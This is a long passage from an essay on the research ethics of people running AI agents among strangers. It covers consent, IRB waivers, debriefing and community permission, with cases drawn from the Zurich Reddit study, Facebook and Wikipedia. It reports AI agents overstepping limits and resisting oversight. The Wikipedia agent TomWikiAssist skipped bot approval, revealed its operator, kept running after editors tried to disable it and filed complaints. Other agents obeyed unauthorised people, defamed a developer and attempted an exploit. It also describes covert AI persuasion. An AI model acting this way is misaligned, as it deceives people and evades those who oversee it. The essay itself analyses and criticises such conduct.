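The 2021 Princeton-Radboud study, by Ross Teixeira, Gunes Acar and Jonathan Mayer, examined how websites handled requests under European and Californian privacy laws, which give people rights over the data that companies hold about them. The researchers built a system that emailed websites under made-up names, without mentioning a study, to ask how they would process such a request. Some of the emails cited the California statute and said that the sender expected a reply within 45 days.

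Princeton's IRB determined that this was not human-subjects research, since the questions were about websites' practices. That is reasonable for a large company, where the email goes to a privacy department that has a standard answer. But many of the recipients ran a small blog or hobby site by themselves, and the California law did not cover them because it applies only to businesses above certain thresholds. Some thought somebody was preparing to sue them, and some paid for legal advice. After complaints spread in December 2021, Mayer apologised. The team stopped the emails, told recipients to disregard the earlier message, and said it would delete the responses.

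When one person runs a website, a question about its policy is a question about what that person does. The IRB's finding that the study had no human subjects also meant that nobody on the committee had to consider how it might affect the people involved. A hobbyist whose agent sends code to volunteers or emails small websites could say, with as much justification as the Princeton team, that the project is about software or policies, but the volunteers would still have to deal with whatever the agent sent.

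### The parity argument

If the legal definition misses cases like these, it may be a poor guide to what a private person owes the people their agent meets. The argument that researchers' duties extend to hobbyists can be put like this:

1. Researchers have duties to seek agreement and limit risk because people have an interest in not being used, or put at risk, without agreeing to it.
2. That interest is the same whether the person acting is a professor, a company or a hobbyist.
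3. So the duties bind hobbyists too, although the forms and committees that universities use to carry them out may not.

Grimmelmann made a similar point about companies in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015). Academics doing what Facebook and OkCupid did would typically have needed consent and an IRB's approval, and the companies had neither. AcaWiki, a site that summarises academic papers, says Grimmelmann wanted the Common Rule itself to cover corporate research on social media users. The parity argument is more modest because it doesn't call for the paperwork.

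The second premise is hard to deny. Someone on r/ChangeMyView who opened up to an invented abuse survivor would have been no better off if a hobbyist had been running the account. The first premise needs more care, because research rules are also meant to spread the burdens of research fairly and stop researchers' self-interest from corrupting the results. Some of this hardly applies to a hobbyist with no results to publish. But the argument only requires that protecting people is enough by itself to justify the duties in the first premise. It seems to be, since we would still want researchers to ask people before putting them at risk even if scientific fraud did not exist.

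Hobbyists also lose less than one might think by skipping the paperwork. Meyer's chapter reduces IRB review to getting feedback from someone less invested in the project than the person running it. A hobbyist can get a rough version of that in an evening by showing the plan to a sceptical friend.

### Professional duties and ordinary trial and error

The obvious reply is that these duties belong to the profession. Doctors must keep secrets that a neighbour may repeat, and researchers accept strict rules in return for public money and trust. In The Laboratorium's *Do You Consent?* (2015), Grimmelmann describes how far academia's culture of careful deliberation is from the technology industry's slogan, "move fast and break things". A hobbyist never joined academia, so perhaps its rules don't apply.

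This explains some duties, such as reporting results accurately or following a university's procedures, but it works badly for covert experiments. The people on r/ChangeMyView did not know that a university was involved, so they could not have been relying on academics' good name when they answered the accounts. They were trusting, as people ordinarily do, that a person who says they were abused at 15 is telling the truth. A hobbyist could have wronged them in the same way at that moment.

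A more serious difficulty for the parity argument is that people experiment on each other all the time. A shopkeeper moves the chocolate nearer to the till to see if it sells better. Someone on a dating site tries two opening lines, and a comedian tests a joke on Tuesday's audience before using it on Friday's. If the argument requires informed consent in all these cases, it is flawed.

I think a principle in Meyer's chapter limits the argument. Depriving people of a choice between experimental conditions is normally a problem only if they had an ethical right to make that choice outside the experiment. Customers have no right to decide where a shopkeeper puts the chocolate, so the shopkeeper may try both places and count the sales. But people have some claim not to be told false stories about sexual abuse by someone trying to change their minds, and they keep that claim even if someone learns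 something from the lie. So the question for an agent's operator is whether what the agent does to people would be acceptable if nobody were measuring the result.

### What about companies?

Companies run experiments on a scale no hobbyist could match. By 2016 Google was running more than 10,000 a year, according to the same chapter. On any given day, a Bing user was in about fifteen. Most of these are A/B tests, which randomly show people one of two versions of something and compare what they do. If nobody asks Bing's users for consent to each test, it seems odd to require a hobbyist running one agent to get it.

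Meyer has defended such tests for years. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) coined the term "A/B illusion" for the mistake of finding it more suspicious to compare two practices than to impose one of them, untested, on everybody. In her example, a chief executive wants employees to save more for retirement and wonders whether to send them a letter saying what colleagues of their age are saving. The executive could send it to everyone on a hunch, and nobody would demand informed consent. People are more likely to object if she sends it to a random half of employees and compares the results, even though this would show her whether the letter works.

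*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people object to an experiment even when they accept both options it compares. In one scenario, a hospital wants doctors to follow a safety checklist and can print it on their badges or on a poster. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, people often rated an experiment comparing two options as less appropriate than giving everyone either one.

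Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argued that the apparent aversion to experiments came from comparing average ratings. Suppose half the participants rate the badge 5 and the poster 1, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 3. If everyone rates the experiment the same as the policy they like less, the experiment averages 1. People then seem to object to experiments as such, when each of them objects only to one of the policies. After correcting for this, the researchers found no aversion to experiments in the seven scenarios they tested.

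Meyer's group answered with five studies in which the same people rated both policies and the experiment, so the averages could not mislead in this way. According to the abstract of *Is randomization repugnant?* (2020), by Heck, Chabris, Watts and Meyer, people often objected to the experiment even when they approved of either policy for everyone. How widely this holds is still disputed. Mazar and colleagues reproduced the effect in the original scenario in 2023 but concluded from six altered versions that it does not generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023) that those versions had changed several other things too. It seems safe to say that some people sometimes object to a harmless comparison, but we don't know how common this is.

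None of this helps an operator much, because Meyer defends only comparisons between two things that would each be acceptable without a test. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView objected to the Zurich team's use of undisclosed bots with invented lives, and would have objected just as much if every post had received the same treatment instead of being assigned one at random. A practice also isn't acceptable just because companies do it. The casino company Caesars once tested whether gamblers would notice slot machines that kept 7% of their money instead of 5%. They didn't, and Caesars adopted the higher rate throughout its casinos.

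Companies also have a justification for their tests that most hobbyists lack. A person who uses Bing every day may get better search results because of the tests they were in. A volunteer who reviews an agent's code has no ongoing relationship with its operator and probably won't benefit from what the operator learns.

Meyer's argument counts against operators who think they are safe because they measure nothing. If imposing something untested on people is no better than testing it on them, then releasing an agent and checking on it occasionally is no better than running a proper study with the same agent. It may well be worse, since strangers take the same risks and nobody learns much.

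### Calling it a "social experiment"

Some operators claim to be experimenting. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a developer's reputation, said they had privately thought of the project as "a kind of social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

Calling a project a "social experiment" probably doesn't change anyone's legal position. An operator in Maryland might have the phrase quoted against them, as Facebook did with "research", but the state's statute depends on whether there was a systematic investigation designed to produce general knowledge. Many projects called social experiments, including most of those on YouTube, are not investigations of that kind.

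Calling the project a social experiment matters morally because it means that people's reactions were part of what the Rathbun operator wanted to see. Even though the operator's stated question, whether an agent could contribute to open-source projects, sounds like a question about software, the operator can't treat those people as accidental participants in a software test. People run experiments because they don't know what will happen, so "I didn't expect that" is a weak excuse for having made no preparations.

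An operator who seriously means to call their project an experiment should be able to say what they wanted to find out, what they were recording, and what would have made them stop. They should have been watching closely enough to notice when that point came, and should be willing to tell the people involved afterwards. If they can't say any of this, they can't use the experiment's value to excuse what it did to people. An operator who calls the project an experiment only after a complaint is in a worse position, because by then it is too late to decide when to stop.

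## Individual consent and the conditions for doing without it

Researchers normally need people's consent before experimenting on them. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) can waive this requirement if the study meets five conditions. Those conditions don't bind most hobbyists, but anyone whose agent talks to strangers has to decide when it is acceptable not to ask for consent, and the American rules are unusually exact about this.

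### What informed consent requires

Under section 46.116 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), researchers must tell people whatever a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part, in language they can understand, and give them time to think it over. Researchers must say that the project is research and explain its purpose, how long it will last and what will happen. They must also describe foreseeable risks, what they will do with records that identify participants, and whom to contact if something goes wrong. They must tell people that they can refuse, or stop at any time, without penalty. Researchers must put the most important points first, and they cannot ask anyone to give up legal rights.

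The hobbyist with an agent on a gardening forum could cover most of this in a short post. It would say that the account is an AI agent, that its operator wants to see over the next month whether people find its advice useful, and that the operator stores people's messages to it and their usernames on a computer. It would also tell people how to contact the operator and how to stop the agent from interacting with them. If someone reads the post and then asks the agent about their tomatoes, the operator can fairly say that person agreed. Someone who never saw the post and gets an unprompted reply elsewhere on the forum has not agreed. The simplest way to get consent is therefore to have the agent answer only people who address it first.

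The bioethicist Samia Hurst thinks consent matters even when a study is not dangerous. People who take part in a study are providing a service, Hurst told Horizons, so researchers have to inform them even about low risks.

### The five conditions for a waiver

An IRB can waive consent only if it finds and documents that a study meets every condition in this table. The other columns roughly judge how well the Zurich study and a hobbyist's agent would meet them.

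| Condition | Zurich study | Hobbyist's agent that replies to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| The research involves no more than minimal risk | Disputed, and doubtful in threads about abuse | Likely on a harmless topic, if the agent's advice is sound |
| The research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver | True only of a narrow version of the team's question | Rarely true, since the operator can label the agent |
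| If the research uses identifiable private information, it could not practicably use it in anonymous form | Probably met, if it applies | Often fails, since counting thank-yous doesn't require names |
| The waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare | Probably fails | Depends on whether the agent deceives people |
| Where appropriate, people will get more information afterwards | Planned from the start | Possible, if the operator keeps good records |

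A study poses minimal risk if the likelihood and severity of harm or discomfort are no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine tests. The University of Zurich thought its study qualified, and this view has some merit, because anyone who posts on Reddit for long enough is likely to argue with a stranger who is lying about who they are.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that manipulating people through deception was low-risk. According to Retraction Watch, Fiesler pointed to the subreddit users' reactions as evidence of harm. If Fiesler is right, a consent waiver would have been very hard to get in the United States, because an IRB cannot grant one for a study above minimal risk.

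To get around this, a reader commenting on the same article suggested that if the subreddit was already full of automated manipulation, the study would have added little. But this depends on whose daily life sets the standard. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent and HIPAA Authorization* uses the daily life of the average person in the general population, not that of the people in the study. Otherwise researchers could expose people to more deception simply because others already deceive them a lot.

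Most of the Zurich comments probably posed minimal risk, since someone who argues about taxes with an AI posing as a veteran loses only a few minutes. But the researchers' filter skipped only posts that needed recent knowledge, so it did not keep the accounts out of threads about sexual violence, where some of the people replying were likely to be survivors. An IRB would have had to consider the risk to survivors as well as to the average user.

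The condition about rights and welfare is harder to interpret. If it included the right to be asked for consent, no study could get a waiver, so it must refer to other rights, such as the right not to be told false stories of abuse. The Zurich study violated that right and broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI.

The condition about private information may not have applied to the Zurich study, because people who post publicly on Reddit can't expect their posts to be private. But the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations also covers private information that a researcher "generates", which might include a guess at someone's ethnicity or politics stored next to their username.

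A hobbyist whose agent gives honest advice about tomatoes could meet most of the conditions for doing without consent, but would usually fail the practicability condition because adding a label takes a minute.

### Can the importance of a study replace consent?

The Zurich researchers and their university defended the study by citing the importance of its subject. Another commenter on the Retraction Watch article argued that few current issues matter more and that the results were well worth any negative effects. WLCM App Studio's *Why I’m Thankful for an Unethical Study* accepts that the study was wrong but welcomes the warning it gave. It also asks why people tolerate manipulation from technology companies when they condemn it in researchers.

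That last question is a good reason to look harder at the companies, but it doesn't justify the study. The argument that the study is important is stronger, and an IRB does consider importance when deciding whether to approve a study. But importance is not one of the conditions for waiving consent. Researchers can cite the value of the knowledge to justify asking volunteers to accept a risk, but under these rules that value doesn't justify imposing the risk on people who haven't volunteered.

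This seems right and is less restrictive than it sounds, because researchers can already get a waiver for a harmless study that asking for consent would ruin. They need to appeal to the study's importance only if it is riskier than that or could have been done with consent.

### Agreeing in advance to be deceived

Consent and deception are compatible if people agree to the deception beforehand. American rules exempt some "benign behavioral interventions" from most requirements, even when researchers mislead people about the study's nature or purpose. The participants must be adults who agreed to take part after learning that the researchers would mislead them or keep them unaware. The intervention must also be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect, and the researchers must have no reason to think that people will find it offensive or embarrassing.

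*Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) comes from SACHRP, a committee that advises the US government on research ethics. It explains that a full review of such interventions would add little, because the risk is low and getting people's agreement in advance respects their autonomy.

An operator could use the same idea without paperwork by inviting people to a chat server for a weekend and explaining that some of the accounts are AI agents, that nobody will say which until Sunday night, and that the agents may make things up about themselves. Everyone who joins has agreed to be deceived within limits they know about. The operator still learns whether people can spot the agents, although the guests will be more suspicious than usual.

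A third commenter on the Retraction Watch article proposed something similar for r/ChangeMyView, citing the philosopher Sissela Bok's point that people can consent to a type of secret without knowing its details. The researchers could have asked members whether they would accept deceptive posts for research. The commenter expected most of them to refuse, but said that this is never an acceptable reason not to ask.

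### Does accepting a platform's terms count as consent?

Facebook's emotional contagion study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014, is the best-known attempt to treat a platform's terms as consent. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. Software classified posts as positive or negative if they contained at least one matching word from a standard list. Facebook hid some of the positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. Each such post had a 10 to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar share of posts chosen at random.

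People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, or roughly one word in a thousand. People who saw less emotional content also posted a little less. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, point out that the study assumes people's word choice on Facebook reliably indicates how they feel.

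The Facebook researchers wrote that all users had given informed consent by agreeing to the company's data use policy when they opened an account. The policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment, when Facebook added the word.

After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern, which warns readers about a paper without retracting it. The editors accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but they were concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. Cornell University, where two of the three authors had worked on the paper, had not reviewed the experiment because Facebook had run it for its own purposes.

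Accepting the policy falls far short of informed consent. Facebook didn't tell users who clicked "agree" about the experiment, its purpose or its length, and they could leave the experiment only by quitting the site. Terms of service also commonly limit a company's liability, but researchers can't use a consent form to escape liability for negligence.

Facebook would have done better to argue that it met the conditions for a waiver. The average effect was tiny, and asking people whether it could try to change their mood would have affected the result. But an average over hundreds of thousands of people is little evidence of how the experiment affected someone who was already depressed that week. Facebook also didn't tell participants afterwards, so most never learned whether they had been in the experiment.

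A hobbyist has an even weaker argument, because people who join Reddit make an agreement with Reddit, not with whoever runs an agent there. People who post in public do accept that strangers will read the post and may answer it. That might cover a sincere reply from a clearly labelled agent on a forum that allows agents, but it doesn't cover a reply from an agent posing as an abuse survivor.

### Was there another way to find out?

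The Zurich researchers said that their study would have been impossible if users had known about the AI. That is true if the question is how people on r/ChangeMyView respond when nobody has told them about AI, but researchers could truthfully say the same of any covert study by building the secrecy into the question. *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, guidance from Brigham Young University's ethics board, requires investigators to justify deception by showing that the alternatives are inadequate.

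OpenAI had already used one of those alternatives. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person or a program* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) describes how the company took posts from the same subreddit, had its models write replies, and asked recruited testers to judge them. The people who wrote the posts had not individually agreed to this, but American rules generally exempt research on public information. The method's main weakness is that testers judge how persuasive an argument looks, whereas the Zurich team wanted to know whether it persuaded the person who held the opposite view.

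Other researchers have tested actual persuasion with consent, by having volunteers talk to a partner without telling them whether it was a person or a model. These experiments do not reproduce everyday conditions, because the volunteers know beforehand that they will discuss a set topic.

The Yale and Columbia experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* comes much closer to everyday life. The researchers built a working chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and told them that they might encounter persuasive information. Participants used the chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

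- For 1,422 people, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was to do so at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally.
- Another 1,106 used the chatbot without that instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

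The covert persuasion moved people by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which is barely distinguishable from zero and about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, this would have meant a shift of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. The covert effect was small partly because 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics.

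These figures can't be compared directly with Zurich's, because the two teams measured different things. Deltas record only the changes of mind that people notice and announce in public. The Yale and Columbia team asked people privately about three statements and compared their answers with those of people whose chatbot had not argued with them. This method can detect shifts much too small for anyone to announce. A shift of 0.05 points, for example, would probably never earn a delta. The method also gives better evidence of a change of mind, since people may award a delta partly as a courtesy to someone who argued well.

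The participants also knew throughout that they were talking to a chatbot, whereas the Zurich accounts posed as people. The Yale and Columbia study therefore can't show how persuasive an AI is when people think it's human, although the experiments with an unidentified partner provide some evidence on this.

The Zurich researchers could reply that people who have agreed to a study are on their guard. The Yale and Columbia team acknowledge that this may have reduced the effect. But the participants who had the open conversation received the same warning and still changed their views a lot, so the warning can't have made them impossible to persuade. Researchers could also measure the effect of warnings directly by giving different participants stronger or weaker ones and comparing the results.

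Even this study stretches the idea of agreeing to deception in advance. Both universities ruled it exempt from the usual requirements, but the exemption described above is for brief interventions, and this one lasted eight weeks. The universities may have been free to apply their own categories because a private funder paid for the research.

Given these alternatives, a covert study is needed only to learn how people respond when they don't know a study is taking place. That is worth knowing, but the Zurich team's answer was unreliable because the team had excluded more than half of its posts. The team's defence also relied on two different questions. It was important to learn whether AI can manipulate people, but researchers can study much of that with consent. Secrecy was necessary only for the much narrower question of how people on one subreddit respond when they don't know about the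 study.

### Testing an agent among volunteers

Most hobbyists want to know something simpler, such as what their agent will do once other people talk to it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Agents of Chaos* with volunteers instead of strangers. They ran OpenClaw agents for two weeks on isolated servers, with email accounts and a private server on the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. They found at least ten significant security breaches. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and one disabled its own email program to protect a secret that a volunteer had asked it to keep.

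A hobbyist could do a smaller version of the study with a few friends. The study's volunteers were experts who had come to cause trouble, so this design would not show how an ordinary forum reacts. It also needs some care, because the agents in the study could send real email and sometimes failed to find the right address for a person they had to contact.

Friends who welcome an agent may not understand what they have agreed to. In *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, Borges and Gill (2026) describe Liv, an agent that Borges built and put into WhatsApp and Signal group chats for two months. They later interviewed twelve group members. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby, and asked it why. She had accepted Liv as part of the group, but nobody had told her that the photo was now in a memory store that belonged to one member and that she could not inspect.

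Borges and Gill conclude that agreeing to an agent's presence is different from agreeing to let it process what people write. Their evidence is limited because the builder studied his own agent among his own friends, but one clear case is enough to show that someone can agree to the agent's presence without understanding the processing.

People who see an "AI agent" label learn only that an agent is present, not that a model company receives their messages or that the operator keeps a copy. This omission may not matter much on a public forum, where anyone can copy a post, but it matters a great deal in private messages and email.

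### When exposing people to harm might be acceptable

Some experiments deliberately expose people to something harmful to see how they respond. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares such experiments to medical challenge studies, in which doctors infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or drug. It gives the Zurich study and the faulty Linux patches as examples of social challenge studies.

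Medical researchers have worked out detailed conditions for trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The study must fill a significant gap in knowledge that no other method could fill, and a competent organisation must run it under independent review. Volunteers must give informed consent and be free to leave. Doctors must use the lowest dose that works, watch the volunteers closely, treat anyone who falls ill and stop the infection from spreading to others. They must not choose people for being vulnerable or unable to refuse.

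Much of this carries over to AI agents. The "dose" might be the number of people an agent approaches and how hard it pushes them. Everyone who reads a thread without replying is a third party who might come to believe a false claim, such as one about a medicine. Choosing participants carefully would mean keeping agents out of support groups. The Yale and Columbia team monitored conversations for signs of trouble. In a pilot, they had a chatbot argue that social media was good for mental health, but told it to drop the argument completely if a user seemed distressed.

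The comparison with medical trials gives little support for skipping consent. Sen and colleagues mention the argument that researchers may sometimes do without it when the public interest is at stake, but the trials they draw on use volunteers. A hobbyist also lacks the independent review and the organisation behind such a trial. An operator who wants to see how people react to an abusive or dishonest agent should therefore test it only on people who have agreed to encounter one.

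### Telling people afterwards

Debriefing matters most when people haven't consented, because it may be the first they hear of the experiment. It can correct false beliefs, so that a member of r/ChangeMyView who was swayed by an invented domestic violence worker can reconsider after learning that no such person existed. Debriefing also lets people complain or ask the researchers to delete their words.

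Debriefing can't replace consent, because people who learn about an experiment afterward can no longer refuse to take part, even if they forgive the researchers or let them keep the data. Finding out can also hurt, especially for someone who confided in an account that turned out to be a program. Retraction Watch reported that after the Zurich study came out, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Keeping the study secret would have preserved that trust only by leaving members mistaken about who they had been talking to.

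Influence can also outlast an experiment. In the Yale and Columbia pilot, the chatbot's case for social media moved people by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and had largely disappeared by nine weeks. The participants had presumably not heard about the hidden instruction in the meantime, so the pilot doesn't show how well a debriefing would have worked, but it suggests that researchers should debrief people soon after an experiment ends.

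Reaching everyone is difficult on a large, anonymous platform because people abandon their accounts, and those who read a thread without replying leave no trace. In *The Ethics of Consent*, Fiesler, Vitak and Zimmer (2025) list debriefing after large experiments among the problems that researchers in their field have been examining. But part of the work is easy to automate, and researchers have built software that notifies everyone in a dataset and lets them opt out.

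The Coalition for Independent Technology Research thinks people deserve to know about experiments on them even when the experimenter is "some random person with a large language model". Such a person is fairly well placed to tell them, because the agent's transcripts contain the username of everyone it answered and the operator can post a follow-up in each thread. The operator should keep a separate log, since an agent can rewrite its own memory, and should contact the moderators first, because dozens of identical messages look like spam. If the platform has already banned the account, the operator may only be able to reach people through the moderators.

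Drafting the debriefing before the agent starts helps because the operator can still change the plan. For a labelled agent that gave gardening advice, a short closing post with a contact address is enough. If the operator would have to tell people that the abuse survivor they tried to comfort was a program, the operator should remove that story from the agent's instructions.

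## Permission from communities and platforms

An agent that acts in public may need permission from the people it talks to, the community, and the platform. Communities give or refuse permission through their moderators and written rules, and platforms do so through their terms of service. An operator can easily have one kind of permission without the others, so an agent may be prohibited even when everyone it talks to has consented.

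### One permission without the others

In New York University's Ad Observatory project, volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the adverts Facebook showed them, so that researchers could study political advertising. Facebook had not agreed to this, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts for breaking its terms. Conversely, Facebook ran its own experiment on users' moods without their meaningful agreement.

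A community can also approve something that its members haven't individually accepted. Reframe Tech, a German project on algorithms, retells a case from the work of the ethnographer R. Stuart Geiger. In 2006 a Wikipedia editor called Hagerman wrote a program that added missing signatures to comments on discussion pages. Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group, the volunteers who review automated editing, approved it, and it worked as intended. Some editors still disliked having software sign for them, and developers eventually let people opt out.

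GitHub lets people run accounts for automated tasks, but no project had to accept code from the agent MJ Rathbun. Matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected the agent's contribution because Matplotlib had reserved that task for human newcomers. PySCF, a chemistry project, flagged the same account, and one of its maintainers suggested blocking it, according to Longterm Wiki.

The Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia's servers, but volunteer editors set its editorial rules, as a spokesperson explained in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). An agent can wrong both groups at once, and large companies' agents do this too. *Wikimedia Detected Activity From OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agents Across Its Platforms* (Gil, 2026) reported that the foundation had found unauthorised edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. The agents had also tried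 and failed to exploit a public note-taking tool, and their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage. Permission from the editors would have covered the edits, but not the attempted exploit or the traffic.

### TomWikiAssist

In early 2026 Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial modelling company Covexent, set an agent called Tom to work on Wikipedia. He told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). Jacobs later said that "there was a bunch of important stuff missing from wikipedia" and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it.

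The fullest account of what followed is The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, titled after the agent's username. The account started editing in the first week of March, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It created several articles, including one on Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the distant future. The Wikipedian judged that article competent enough to pass a casual review but not an expert one. Volunteers caught the agent on 6 March, so its later claim that it had been editing "for weeks" doesn't fit these dates.

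Those volunteers check every new article, and they recognised the prose as AI-generated. An editor named SecretSpectre left a standard warning on the account's talk page. The agent admitted what it was and added a notice to its user page. In *Being Flagged* (2026), a post on its own blog, it claimed that it checked its citations against publishers' databases. It also listed its mistakes, such as wrong years and doubtful judgements about which subjects deserved an article. Another volunteer had already found citation errors in its article on Constitutional AI, a method of training models on written principles, and the agent fixed them the same day.

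Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. Another editor tried to disable the agent by technical means, and it went quiet for a few days. Lebleu then used the talk page, which blocked accounts can normally still edit, to ask what the agent was for and whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. The agent replied that Jacobs had set a general direction, that it had picked the articles, and that he had not reviewed the edits before they went live. It also gave his full name, although Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing people's identities.

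When an editor tried to disable the agent again, it kept running. According to The Wikipedian, public code records indicated that the operator had changed the agent's software between the two attempts. The agent then posted a formal complaint on its talk page. It accused an editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", of harassment for trying to shut it down, and of attacking a private individual by asking who its operator was. The block kept it from filing the complaint on the proper noticeboard, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file it there. An administrator responded by removing its access to the talk page.

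On 12 March the agent published *The Interrogation* (2026), in which it called the block "fair" but objected to the editors' questions about who ran it. The post left out the formal complaint. The agent also wrote about the episode on Moltbook, where it told other agents about the editors' countermeasure. These posts are poor evidence of what the agent would have done on its own, because Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience.

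Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction". He was "surprised how upset some people got", according to the title of his Nieman Lab interview, listed in *The Weekly Wrap* (2026). He thought people were disoriented and terrified, and said he was trying to empathise with them.

Jacobs has a point about some of the editors' conduct. One of them asked the agent to identify Jacobs's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, then emailed the account to ask "Is this Bryan?" But the editors needed to know who was responsible for the account, and Jacobs could have told them before the agent made any edits. According to Malwarebytes, the agent later said it had skipped the approval process because the process was slow. It is slow partly because volunteers run it, and they had to spend their time on the agent anyway.

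### How Wikipedia approves a bot

Wikipedia has had bots for most of its history. In 2020, they accounted for about 10% of all activity on the site, according to Route Fifty's *Building the bots that keep Wikipedia fresh* (2020). They fix typos and broken links, catch vandals and welcome newcomers. Wikipedia's bot policy requires them to be harmless and useful, have approval, use their own accounts and have a responsible operator.

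To get approval, the operator files a public request that describes the task, the pages it will affect and how fast the bot will edit. Any editor can comment. If the task looks sensible, a member of the Bot Approvals Group allows a short trial and people check the results. In a 2008 discussion on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page (*Bot policy/Archive 23*), an editor gave 50 or 100 edits as the usual length of a trial. A bot's user page must name the operator's account. The operator remains responsible for every edit, must answer questions promptly and politely, and is expected to stop the bot if it malfunctions. If the operator doesn't stop it, administrators can block it.

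An operator doesn't need approval for a bot that edits only the operator's own user pages, as long as it isn't disruptive. Jacobs could have had the agent write there, shown some editors the results, and asked whether they wanted any of it.

Wikipedia's policy on experiments states that the site is not a public laboratory. Researchers can generally analyse articles and discussions because these are already public. But the policy forbids projects that disrupt the community or damage articles, even temporarily, and researchers who run them can lose their right to edit. Anyone planning something controversial should first raise it on the Village Pump, the site's general discussion board. Researchers should also explain on their user pages who they are and what they intend to do, and leave alone any editors who have asked not to be studied.

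### Why the system missed an agent

The bot policy covered TomWikiAssist because it applies to all automated editing, whatever its speed. But approval works only if the operator applies for it. When operators didn't apply, editors could usually spot their bots by speed. In the 2008 discussion, one editor described waking up to find that a malfunctioning bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. Another rule, on "bot-like editing", lets editors treat careless mass editing as a problem whether a program or a person is doing it, but this rule is also aimed at speed and volume, and TomWikiAssist edited at about the pace of a person.

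The agent would also have been hard to assess if Jacobs had applied. Reviewers approve a task, such as repairing a certain kind of broken link, and a trial of 50 edits gives them a fair idea of what the next 50,000 will look like. "Contribute to articles you find interesting" doesn't define a task, so 50 good edits about forecasting would show little about how the agent would handle a living politician's biography, or whether it would react badly to criticism. The Zurich ethics committee had a similar problem when it reviewed comments that a model had not yet written. Reviewers could address this by approving an agent for a much narrower task, such as listing dead links for a person to repair.

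Human readers caught TomWikiAssist within days, but they relied on its prose style. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which disguised its internet connection and ignored warnings. According to ForkLog, Lebleu thought the editors were lucky that TomWikiAssist had been open about itself. A discussion on the Village Pump about what to do about AI agents had been running since mid-February, so Jacobs could have asked the community for its opinion two weeks before his agent's first edit.

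### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

Even with approval as a bot, TomWikiAssist would not have been allowed to create articles. On 24 November 2025, English Wikipedia had already adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025).

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors replaced their guideline on language models with a stricter one. According to Gizmodo, it bans people from using language models to write or rewrite the text of articles, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and use the suggestions they have reviewed, provided the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to help translate articles from other language editions into English. The guideline applies only to the English edition. Spanish Wikipedia also bans using language models to create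 or expand articles, but without the same exceptions for editing and translation, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*.

Lebleu, who had blocked TomWikiAssist, proposed the new guideline. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. But the change was mainly a response to text that people pasted in from chatbots, which editors had been struggling with for months, rather than to one agent. Earlier attempts at a strict rule had failed because the community was divided, but Lebleu described "holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry", as quoted by Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026), in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*. The final vote was 40 to 2, according to Beutler Ink's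 *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*.

Editors also made it easier to clean up afterwards. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, in force by early June 2026, lets them undo a whole series of edits without checking each one. The following conditions apply:

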